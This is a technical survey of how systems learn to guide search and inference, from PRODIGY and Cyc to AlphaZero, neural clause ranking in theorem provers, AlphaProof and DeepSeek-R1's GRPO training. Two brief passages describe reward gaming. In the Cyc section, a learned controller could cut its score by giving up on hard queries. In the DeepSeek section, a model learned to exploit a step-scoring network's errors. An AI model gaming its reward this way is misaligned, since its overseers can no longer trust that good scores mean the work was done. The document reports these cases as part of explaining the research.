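With 900 learned rules, the planner is no faster than it was with none, and with 2,000 it takes more than twice as long. Better rules would only delay this slowdown, because the time they can save is limited by the length of the solution, while the time spent matching rules grows for as long as the system keeps adding them.

Francis and Ram see two ways around the problem. A system may converge on a limited set of rules, and good indexing or parallel hardware may keep the matching time from ever exceeding the time the rules save. A system can also store whole solutions, as case-based reasoners do, then look one up at the start of each problem and adapt it. In the example, the lookup happens once instead of 100 times. If comparing a problem with a stored case also took 0.1 milliseconds, and adapting the case took 100 steps at 10 milliseconds each, the system could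 store 90,000 cases before the lookup cancelled out the time saved.

Minton's own solution was to have PRODIGY monitor each rule after learning it and discard any that took more time to match than it was estimated to save. PRODIGY kept about 20% of the rules. It also rewrote rules into a more compact form that was faster to test. Minton tested the system in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY was consistently two to three times as fast with learned rules as without them, and close to its speed with hand-written ones. Both compacting and discarding rules were critical to this result.

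Those results are good, but smaller than one might expect. Given combinatorial explosion, rules that remove options at every step should help more as problems get harder. Zito-Wolf looked for this pattern in Minton's data but found no clear sign of it. He also notes that the training problems came in order of increasing difficulty, because PRODIGY learned its most useful rules from simple examples. In practical use, problems may not arrive in that order.

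### COMPOSER

*COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) was designed to fix two weaknesses in PRODIGY's check on its rules. PRODIGY estimated from a single example how much time a rule saves, then credited the rule with that amount every time it applied. It also treated rules as independent. Suppose two rules steer the planner away from the same dead end. Each takes 0.3 milliseconds to test and saves 0.5 per test on average, so each looks worth keeping. Together they still save only 0.5 milliseconds but take 0.6 to test. Gratch and DeJong had found that such mistakes could leave PRODIGY up to ten times slower than before learning.

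COMPOSER uses PRODIGY's planner and its method of proposing rules, but evaluates each new rule before using it. While the planner solves a training problem, the system tests the conditions of the candidate rules and records what effect each would have had, without applying it. It then adds up, from the trace, the time spent on paths that a candidate would have avoided, and subtracts the time spent testing it. Each problem gives one measurement of a rule's value, and one trace can provide measurements for every candidate.

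The system then needs to decide when it has enough measurements. If X is the average value of a rule over n problems and V² is the variance, COMPOSER waits until

(V/X)² < n/a²

where a depends on the confidence required and is about 1.64 for the 90% that Gratch and DeJong chose. A rule that saves 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, needs 25 problems. If it saved only half a second with the same spread, it would need 390. When one or more candidates pass with a positive average, COMPOSER adopts the best and throws away the statistics on all the others, because their value may be different now that the planner behaves differently. It removes candidates that turn out to be harmful.

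Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER's criterion with PRODIGY's original check and three other criteria on three domains, in most cases with 100 training problems, 100 test problems and eight repetitions. Every system generated rules by the same method, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing which rules to keep. COMPOSER did best in all three domains. In one, BIN-WORLD, it did so by adopting no rules at all. Apparently no available rule there saved more time than it took to use, and the systems with looser criteria made the planner slower.

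COMPOSER's caution requires extra work, since it tests candidate rules without benefiting from their advice. PALO, an even stricter method, offered a firmer guarantee but adopted no rules within 100 training problems. It eventually beat COMPOSER in one domain, after far more training. COMPOSER also cannot properly judge rules that prefer one option to another, such as the one about the drill press. The trace shows how much work went into a rejected branch, but the planner may never have explored the preferred one, so the system would have to run the planner again to measure the work saved.

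### Learning to order Cyc's inferences

PRODIGY's domains were far smaller than Cyc, a project to store common-sense knowledge in logical form. In *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues (2007) worked with ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc with millions of assertions and about a thousand specialised reasoning modules. They replaced one component of its hand-written control with a learned one.

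Cyc divides inference control among three components. The Strategist monitors time and memory and interrupts queries that exceed the limits on either. The Tactician sets the order of the tactics, which are single units of work such as splitting a question in two or looking up a fact. The Worker carries them out. The existing Tactician picks the tactic that scores best on a few features, including how many answers the tactic is likely to generate. Cyc's programmers had spent years tuning it. Taylor and colleagues trained a replacement and left the other two components alone. As with the inference queue of Brody and colleagues, bad choices could slow Cyc down or make it miss answers, but could not make its inferences unsound.

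The learned Tactician consists of five small neural networks, one for each type of tactic it handles. Each network begins with five inputs and one output, a score for the tactic. The networks are trained with NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with 100 sets of networks with random weights. It tests each set on the training queries and breeds the next generation from the best, changing the weights and sometimes adding new connections or units. This method doesn't require labels for which tactic was right at each step, which would be very hard to work out for a query that takes thousands of steps.

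Taylor and colleagues computed an overall score, to be made as low as possible, by counting the tactics used over all the queries and adding 10,000 for every query that the old Tactician could answer and the new one could not. Without this penalty, the easiest way to lower the score would be to declare hard queries unanswerable. A Tactician that gave up after 5 tactics on a query that needs 3,000 would save 2,995. With the penalty, giving up on that query adds 10,005 to the score instead of 3,000. Most queries took the old Tactician fewer than 10,000 tactics, so giving up rarely lowered the score.

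The team ran the evolution three times, using 382 queries for training and a separate set of 381 for testing. After generation 14, the best networks from every run beat the hand-tuned Tactician on the test queries. Since the penalty can only count against the learned networks, they must have used fewer steps than the Tactician.

The learned Tactician was slower than the hand-tuned one, needing an average of 1,356 seconds of processor time for the test set, compared with 1,271. The first generation had taken 2,013 seconds, so learning had clearly helped. Taylor and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the messages that had to pass between Cyc's inference engine and the external program running the networks. The hand-tuned Tactician was part of the engine itself.

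They later built the learned Tactician into the engine, which removed that handicap, but the results were still mixed. Its median time to a first answer was about half that of the old Tactician. Its mean time was about 30% longer, because it did badly on a few very long queries that made up much of the total time. Of 1,648 queries, 13 were answered only by the old Tactician and 9 only by the learned one.

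Most of the improvement came from starting many queries with a different problem-solver. The learned Tactician chose one that delivers its first results quickly, whereas the old Tactician chose a version that takes longer to produce any results but finds all the answers slightly sooner. The networks learned to favor a quick first answer because the training score rewarded it. This may well be better for someone waiting at a screen, but a user who wants every answer would prefer the old Tactician.

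The experiment also left much of the control to hard-coded rules. The engine still discarded some tactics before they reached the networks, and could skip others that the networks recommended. The learned Tactician handled five of the eight tactic types, and the tests excluded queries that require Cyc to turn one problem into another by applying a general rule. The search space grows fastest for those queries, so better control would matter most there.

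### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, planned to find control rules by looking for statistical patterns in past inferences. Its reasoner can work backwards from a question, as MYCIN did. The project would record these searches, including the steps that led nowhere, and mine the records for circumstances in which a particular inference rule tended to lead to an answer. The reasoner would then use these patterns, each with a probability, to choose its next steps. Nil Geisweiller, one of the project's developers, built a prototype for small artificial problems.

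The successor project, Hyperon, has a new programming language, MeTTa, in which programs can inspect and rewrite other programs. Control rules can therefore have the same form as the knowledge they govern, as they did in Davis's system. Unlike PRODIGY's proofs, mined patterns don't require a complete theory of the domain, but it takes many traces to tell a real regularity from a coincidence. The reasoner must still check at each step which patterns match, so Minton's condition applies to them too.

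## Learned scores inside a fixed search loop

A neural network can replace a whole collection of control rules. At each state, the system runs one network to score every option instead of testing hundreds of rules. A hand-written loop then uses the scores to choose the next step, as in the Cyc experiment. Minton's condition still applies, because computing the scores takes time.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using Monte Carlo tree search. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value that estimates the game's result, on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (win) (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

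Both outputs enter the PUCT formula. The move probabilities become the prior, P(s,a), and the search averages the network's value estimates to get Q(s,a). The rest of the formula is hand-written. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the policy controls the breadth of the tree and the value controls its depth. With a value estimate, the search can judge a line of play without following it to the end of the game.

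AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays against itself. Before each move it runs a search, converts the visit counts into probabilities π, and picks a move from them. When the game ends with result z, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted value v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.

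The same method would work for make 24. Suppose the network gives 4 × 7 a probability of 0.7 and 8 ÷ 8 a probability of 0.3, but the search runs 20 simulations on 4 × 7 and 80 on 8 ÷ 8. The second term is then 1.03, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network learned to give them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The next search would start from these better priors and could use its simulations to search deeper.

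This works because the search concentrates its visits on moves with high Q values. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that the value estimates must be accurate enough, which can be a problem early in training. Each game provides only one result for training the value, but a set of move probabilities for every turn.

Silver and colleagues played the trained AlphaZero against Stockfish, a leading chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules, in 100 games with one minute per move for each program. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network made up for searching almost 900 times fewer positions. The programs ran on different hardware, with AlphaZero using four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) and Stockfish using 64 processor threads.

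### Ranking clauses

A theorem prover can similarly learn from the proofs it finds. After each proof, it can label every clause it selected as useful or useless, depending on whether the clause ended up in the proof. ENIGMA, an extension of the prover E, learns to tell the two groups apart and uses its predictions to choose the given clause. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) says that in 2019 ENIGMA became the first learning-guided prover to achieve large improvements over the best conventional provers.

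Jakubův and Urban (2019), in *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*, tested learned scores on 57,880 problems from Mizar, a library of formal mathematics. They ran a well-tuned version of the theorem prover E for 10 seconds on each problem, trained a set of decision trees on the results, and ran E again with the learned scores. They repeated this several times, adding the new proofs to the training data. The original version solved 14,933 problems and the best trained version solved 25,397, or 70% more, in the same time. With triple the time limit, the original version still solved only 15,554. The training and test problems came from the same library, but the improvement can't just be memorisation, because E first solved each new problem without having seen its proof.

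At first, the learned scores worked much better when combined with the old heuristic. After one round of training, E solved 16,574 problems when the model chose every clause, but failed on 2,723 that the original version could solve. When the model and the old heuristic each chose about half the clauses, E solved 20,366 problems and failed on only 782 that the original version could solve. The best model gained much less from the combination. E solved 25,100 problems with that model alone and 25,397 with the heuristic added.

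A prover generates thousands of clauses per second, so even a small delay per clause matters. Jakubův and Urban found that deeper decision trees slowed E by about 30% but still let it solve more problems. Neural networks are usually slower than decision trees. In *ENIGMA-NG*, Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues (2019) recovered much of the lost time by building the network's calculations into the prover's data structures.

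*Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (Suda, 2021) describes a network for Vampire that further reduced the computation needed to evaluate clauses, in a system later known as Deepire. The network uses only a clause's derivation, meaning the axioms and inference rules that led to it, and not its content. It represents each clause as a short list of numbers, which it calculates from the parent clauses' lists without going through the whole derivation again. Vampire also evaluates a clause only when it reaches the front of the queue. Many never do, because a successful run usually ends with far more clauses waiting than processed. The network improved Vampire's performance by 41% in real time on a selection of problems from SMT-LIB, a library that includes many problems about arithmetic and data structures.

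The system that Suda built in 2025 replaces the age and weight queues with a single queue ordered by a network's scores. During training, a waiting clause C with score l_C has the selection probability

e^(l_C) / Σ_D e^(l_D)

where the sum covers all waiting clauses D. For three clauses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The training procedure goes back through successful runs and, at each selection, adjusts the network to make the clauses that ended up in the proof more likely. If only the second clause was in the proof, its score rises relative to the others. When solving new problems, Vampire simply takes the clause with the highest score.

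Suda compared the two versions on TPTP problems that the network had not trained on, with a limit of 30 billion processor instructions, or about 10 seconds, per problem. The network increased the number solved by 17.8%, and a more elaborate training procedure raised this to 20%. The part of the network that analyses the whole problem runs only once, at the start, but the network still used nearly 12 billion of the 30 billion instructions, leaving much less for inferences. However, on problems both versions solved, Vampire needed on average 5.5 times fewer selections with the network. With a longer time limit, the system solved 49 problems that no prover on record had solved.

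Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, trained a separate network of this kind for each of four problem collections. The table shows how many problems Vampire's default strategy solved with and without the network, under the same time limit of about 12 seconds. The TPTP figures are for the training problems, and the others are for unseen problems.

| Collection | Problems | Without network | With network | Change |
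|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | +27.6% |
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | +101.0% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | +24.7% |
| CoqHammer | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | +93.5% |

These large gains didn't transfer between collections. A network trained on one collection usually made Vampire perform worse than its default on another. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle the way each collection encodes its problems, and less about how to control a prover in general. One network trained on all four collections, which took 17 days, did almost as well as the four networks trained on a single collection each.

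The gains also shrink when a prover can try many strategies in turn, as the strongest provers do. After a 20-day search for good strategies, adding neural strategies to the conventional ones increased the number of TPTP problems covered by only 4.1%. The advantage was greater in about the first 12 seconds, when the combined schedule solved 76.1% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the conventional one.

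### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs. A Lean user starts with a goal and applies tactics, small programs that simplify the goal or split it into several others. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network, which takes the current goals and hypotheses, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

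A Go program can list all its legal moves, but a tactic is a piece of text and there is no complete list. AlphaProof therefore samples some tactics from its policy, tries them in Lean and discards those that fail. If the search keeps returning to a state, it samples more. It chooses among them with PUCT, where

Q(s,a) = γ^(−V(s,a) − 1)

and V(s,a) is minus the estimated number of tactics remaining. If γ were 0.9, an option with one tactic remaining would score 1, and an option with five remaining would score about 0.66.

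When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof has to prove all the parts. If the base case of an induction needs 2 more tactics and the inductive step needs 10, the search gives the whole state the value of the longer branch, −10. At these splits, the search also replaces Q with 1 − Q so that it works on the harder part first. Unlike AlphaZero, which has to commit to a move before continuing the game, AlphaProof keeps one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

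AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written Lean proofs. For reinforcement learning, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a wrong translation could be useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. AlphaProof learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, whereas AlphaZero learns from the visit counts of every search. Reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days.

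Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

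Searching for 12 hours instead of 2 minutes solved another 10.5% of the IMO problems and 11.5% of the Putnam problems. For the last two rows, a language model wrote variants of each difficult problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on them before trying the original again. This improved the network's suggestions without changing the search loop. The table doesn't show whether this is a better use of computation than a longer search, because 50 TPU-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours.

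At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after experts had translated them into Lean. It took two to three days to solve each one. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised geometry system, together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

### Tree search and whole proofs

Other systems have a language model write the whole proof before Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the model can start again or use Lean's error messages to repair it. Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof* that writing the whole proof at once is harder in one respect, because the model has to work out how each tactic changes the goals. A step-by-step prover gets this information from Lean. However, any capable language model can write whole proofs without special training or search software.

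Repairing a failed proof is much more efficient than starting again, at least with a strong general-purpose model. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a sample of 100 Putnam problems. Even many independent attempts rarely solved the harder ones. Showing the model its last attempt and Lean's error messages produced the largest improvement of any change they tested. The next largest came from letting it remember earlier failures. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average, at 20% lower cost, than when it reread its last five attempts.

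Repair can also keep a model from abandoning a flawed approach. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 with repair solved 57 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, while Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 with independent attempts. Pythagoras-Prover did better at larger budgets, solving 93 problems with 2,048 attempts, compared with 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 184 attempts and repair. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) suggests that later corrections often retain an early logical error from the first attempt. The two models were also trained differently, which may account for some of the difference.

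*Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) combines fresh attempts with repairs by searching a tree of whole proofs. The root is the theorem, and every other node is a failed proof with its error messages. The system extends the root by writing a new proof and any other node by repairing its proof. A value network learns to score nodes from pairs of them. In a series of repairs that succeeded, later attempts should score higher than earlier ones, and the root should score higher than a failed proof that never led to a successful one. The system converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula as Suda's training procedure, so every node has some chance of selection. At comparable budgets, it achieved the best published PutnamBench results for models with around 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

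The closest to a matched comparison between step-by-step search and whole-proof generation is on miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems. Kripner and Straka cite results for two provers with 32 billion parameters each. BFS-Prover-V2, which searches step by step, solved 86.1%, and Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, solved 88.1% with 32 attempts per problem. The difference is small, and the two may not have used the same amount of computation. The strongest systems of both kinds solve nearly all the problems. AlphaProof and Seed-Prover, a whole-proof system, both reached 99.6%, though AlphaProof used a corrected version of the benchmark.

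PutnamBench is harder, and Requena and colleagues report that agents that write and repair whole proofs hold the top places. They rank Aleph, from the company Logical Intelligence, first. The company's page *Aleph prover* reports that Aleph had 35 problems left by its third run, in January 2026, and solved 31 of them with a limit of $1,000 per problem. The company has not published a detailed description of how Aleph works.

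In late 2026 whole-proof agents are ahead, but they tend to use much larger and more recent language models, so their lead is weak evidence about which method of control is better. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small model with tree search could compete at equal computation. Their openly available prover, NanoProof, is similar to AlphaProof and solved 50.8% of miniF2F with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation.

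### What a ranking can change

As in Cyc, a network that only ranks inferences can't make them unsound. The loop can also stop at a fixed budget, however highly the network scores the next step. Fair exploration is harder to guarantee, but the loop can preserve it by regularly selecting the oldest clause, as E can do when it alternates between a model and a conventional heuristic. Suda's single queue doesn't do this, so a clause with a low score could wait forever. Similarly, AlphaProof can't try a tactic that its policy never proposes.

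Discarding low-scoring options can remove the solution, as careless reject rules could in PRODIGY. In *An Evaluation of Strategies to Train More Efficient Backward-Chaining Reasoners*, Jia, Johnson and colleagues (2023) trained a network to score combinations of goals and rules in a program that works backwards from a question. They also had the program return to its standard search order below a certain depth, in case the network's scores were poor. When the program skipped low-scoring combinations altogether, many queries failed under two of the three ways of representing the rules to the network, because some of the steps they needed had received low scores.

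Good clause ranking can make up for large weaknesses elsewhere in a prover. Chvalovský and colleagues removed restrictions that normally stop Vampire from drawing many unnecessary inferences. Without a network, this cut the share of TPTP problems solved from 55.3% to 40.4%. With a trained network choosing the clauses, the unrestricted version solved 61.3%, more than the ordinary prover without a network. The restrictions were still useful, because the ordinary prover with a network solved 70.3%.

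A network that ranks clauses can't remove irrelevant axioms, split a theorem into lemmas or change the inference rules. Chvalovský and colleagues trained networks for five Vampire strategies and counted how many problems each strategy solved that the earlier ones hadn't. The fourth strategy solved the fewest problems alone but added 338 new ones, while the third and fifth added 98 and 73. Only the fourth filtered out axioms unlikely to be relevant before starting, which is probably why it could solve problems that the others couldn't.

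NanoProof also needed hand-written improvements to its search. Kripner and Straka found that 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that the prover was already trying to prove, so they had the program discard those tactics. The network often proposed the same tactic several times, and forcing it to vary the first part of each tactic raised the share of problems solved by 2 percentage points in a test with small search budgets. The network could learn to propose better tactics, but it could not add either procedure to the search loop.

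The same limit applies to loops around a chain of thought. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a program pauses a language model after each step and considers a short, fixed list of words that could begin the next step, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then". One trained score estimates whether a word will lead to a correct answer, and another estimates how close it will bring the model to finishing. On four benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of two small models by 4.0 and 3.5 percentage points and shortened their answers by about 22%. The network learned when to use each word, but it could not add a word to the list or make the program look two steps ahead.

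*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) loosens this restriction by replacing the numerical score with a language model. The model reviews the attempts so far and proposes, in words, which overall strategy to try next.

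## Models that learn to carry out the search themselves

A learned score can improve the results of a search loop but can't change how the loop works. Researchers have therefore also trained networks to do the loop's work themselves, including remembering what has been tried and choosing where to backtrack. The first designs did this in the network's internal activations, while later models write the search out as text.

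### Training the parts of a tree search

Much of the early work used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, kept the outline of Monte Carlo tree search and replaced its formulas with neural networks. An MCTSnet stores a list of 128 numbers for each state, instead of a visit count and an average value for each action, and training determines what the numbers mean. One network fills in the list for a new state, another chooses which branch to follow, a third updates each state's list from the state below it, and a fourth reads the list at the root and picks the move. The sequence of phases in each simulation and the exact simulator that computes the result of each move remained hard-coded.

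The networks learned to copy moves from an ordinary tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. With only 25 simulations per move, the trained system solved 84% of levels. Ordinary tree search with a learned value function solved about 30% with the same number of simulations, and needed 20 times as many to match the trained system. Adding a learned policy to the ordinary search raised its score to about 65%.

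Choosing branches was the hardest part to train, because one search involves many such choices but produces only one move. Guez and colleagues measured the error in the system's answer after every simulation and credited each simulation with the improvement that followed. If the error fell from 1.5 to 1.2 during the tenth simulation, the choices in that simulation received a credit of 0.3. They also received partial credit for later improvements, and training worked better when that credit was smaller for more distant simulations. But a version that chose its branches at random already did reasonably well, so much of the gain came from better use of what the search found.

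### Thinking before the first move

A year later, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) removed the tree and the simulator. Their network's memory is laid out in the same grid as the puzzle, and the network updates it several times before each move. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for the best conventional network they tried.

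The team tested whether the network was planning by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The puzzle doesn't change during that time, so any benefit must come from the extra computation. The network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same effect on medium and hard levels with up to five steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On some levels the network normally pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and standing still for six steps at the start prevented this mistake.

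Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, but many definitions require a system to simulate possible futures with an explicit model. Their tests can't show whether a network plans in this sense, and later researchers looked for plans inside the network.

They also compared learned and fixed search on the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search, using a small recurrent network to suggest moves, solved 94% but took 10 hours. The comparison doesn't show which would solve more levels in equal time.

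### Copying A* and then improving on it

Those networks had to discover how to search. A more direct method is to run a hand-written search algorithm, record each step as text, and train a language model to write such records itself. In principle, the text can record any search if it is long enough. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can simulate any computation of t steps if it can write t pieces of text.

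In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) recorded A* solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. For a maze, the record lists every square that A* queues or explores, with the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining, and ends with the solution. They trained some models on records with solutions and others on solutions alone. On mazes, the models that wrote out the search found the best path more often than larger solution-only models trained on ten times as many examples. The gap grew with the size of the maze, though the search models' output was 10 to 100 times longer.

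The team then trained a model to search in fewer steps than A*. The model had learned from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so it could generate different searches for the same puzzle. For each training puzzle, they sampled 32 searches and replaced the original record with the shortest one if it was shorter than the record and ended in an optimal solution. They then trained the model on the new set. They named the model produced after three rounds Searchformer. The table gives results for 200 new Sokoban puzzles.

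| Training | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |
| A* records | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| A* records | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |

When Searchformer found an optimal solution, its search was on average 26.8% shorter than that of A*. The shorter search doesn't mean less computation, because a neural network has to generate every step, and Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple conventional programs solve these puzzles easily. A* is guaranteed to find an optimal solution with the estimate they used, whereas Searchformer failed to find one on about 6% of the puzzles. The search records used for training may also grow exponentially with the length of the solution, so training on harder problems would take a great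 deal of computation.

### Stream of Search

Other models learned from written searches in Countdown, the larger form of make 24. In a small example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the target is 10 and the numbers are 2, 3 and 5. The search tries 2 × 5 and then 2 × 3, marks four results as failures and goes back to the start twice before finding 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. The model receives only the puzzle and has to write the whole search, including the failed attempts.

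Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used 12 hand-written strategies to generate 500,000 searches of this kind for puzzles with four numbers. They trained a model with 250 million parameters on all the searches, although only 57% had reached the target, and it solved 51.3% of new puzzles. The same model trained only on correct solutions solved 25.7%, even though it had seen solutions to all 500,000 puzzles.

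The states the search model visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before trying another. The overlap score was only 0.57 out of 1, so the model didn't simply copy one strategy. It also did its own arithmetic, which ordinary code handles in a conventional search, and made about two errors per search.

Two kinds of further training improved the model. In the first, the model generated searches and trained on those that succeeded, which raised its accuracy to 55.6% after three rounds. The second used reinforcement learning, with a second copy of the model as the value function and a reward for correct, short searches. This method raised accuracy to 56.5% and cut arithmetic errors to about 0.7 per search.

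Gandhi and colleagues also tested the improved models on 10,000 training puzzles that the hand-written searches had failed to solve, and the models solved about 36% of them. However, the training data included a search by only one of the 12 strategies for each puzzle, and another strategy might have solved it. The models solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve, which is better evidence that they had learned something new, though not very much.

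### A* post-training

Opedal and colleagues trained two existing language models, the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, to carry out A* search. The training text lists logical inferences in the order A* makes them, each with its premises and rule. A test answer counts as correct only if the whole proof is valid. Before training, the models' accuracy was close to zero. After training on the searches and then reinforcement learning, the larger model reached 93.5% on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in English. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given worked examples but no special training, reached 79.6%.

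More efficient searches sometimes made worse training data. Opedal and colleagues produced training searches with three estimates of the remaining work: zero, a rough estimate based on which rules depend on which, and the exact value. On ProofWriter, which has a fairly small search space, both informative estimates worked better than zero. On DeepRD, which has a much larger one, models trained with the exact estimate proved relatively few theorems, and those trained with zero did best on new problems. A search guided by the exact value makes few detours, so its record contains the right choices but not how to find them. The model has to estimate the remaining work itself, which is hard in a large space. This is probably also why training on solutions alone did badly in Countdown and the mazes.

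For reinforcement learning, the team tried rewarding efficiency as well as correctness. An invalid proof earned nothing, and a valid one earned

2^(1 − x/x*)

where x is the sum of the A* priorities, f, over the statements used as premises and x* is the same sum for A*'s own search. A proof that matches A* earns 1, and one with twice the total earns 0.5. On ProofWriter, rewarding correctness alone produced the most accurate models, while the other rewards made their proofs more efficient.

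### DeepSeek-R1

All of these written searches began with an algorithm that people had chosen. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a large language model to reason without showing it any searches. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. Its instructions were to write its reasoning before its answer. A program checked its answers to mathematics problems against the known results and ran its code on tests. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and the format of the response, not on how the model had reasoned.

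The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, in this case 16, and each receives a reward r. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, they don't show the model which to prefer. The group average does the job of a value function, so there is no need to train a second network as Gandhi and colleagues did.

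Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For each attempt, it tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change the probability too much in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving away. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

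Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Partway through solving an equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait" and went back over its first steps.

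People still set the number of attempts and the maximum response length. When they raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text), both accuracy and response length jumped. R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.

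DeepSeek had also tried more direct ways to train and guide the reasoning, including a process reward model, a network that scores each intermediate step. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons for dropping it. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define and hard to check. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scoring network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking, and retraining the scorer would have complicated the process.

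DeepSeek's other attempt was Monte Carlo tree search over the text. DeepSeek could not train a value function accurate enough to guide the search, so the model could not keep improving from its own searches as AlphaZero does. AlphaProof made a similar design work, but in Lean, which checks every tactic. DeepSeek's attempts came early in one project, so they show that these methods were difficult for ordinary text but don't rule them out.

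### When a long search beats separate attempts

A model can spend extra computation on one long chain of thought, in which it learns from its failures, or on many separate attempts. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) worked out conditions under which the long chain needs far fewer attempts.

Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. Each separate attempt succeeds with probability 0.8^50, or about once in 70,000 tries. With 100 steps, it succeeds about once in 5 billion tries.

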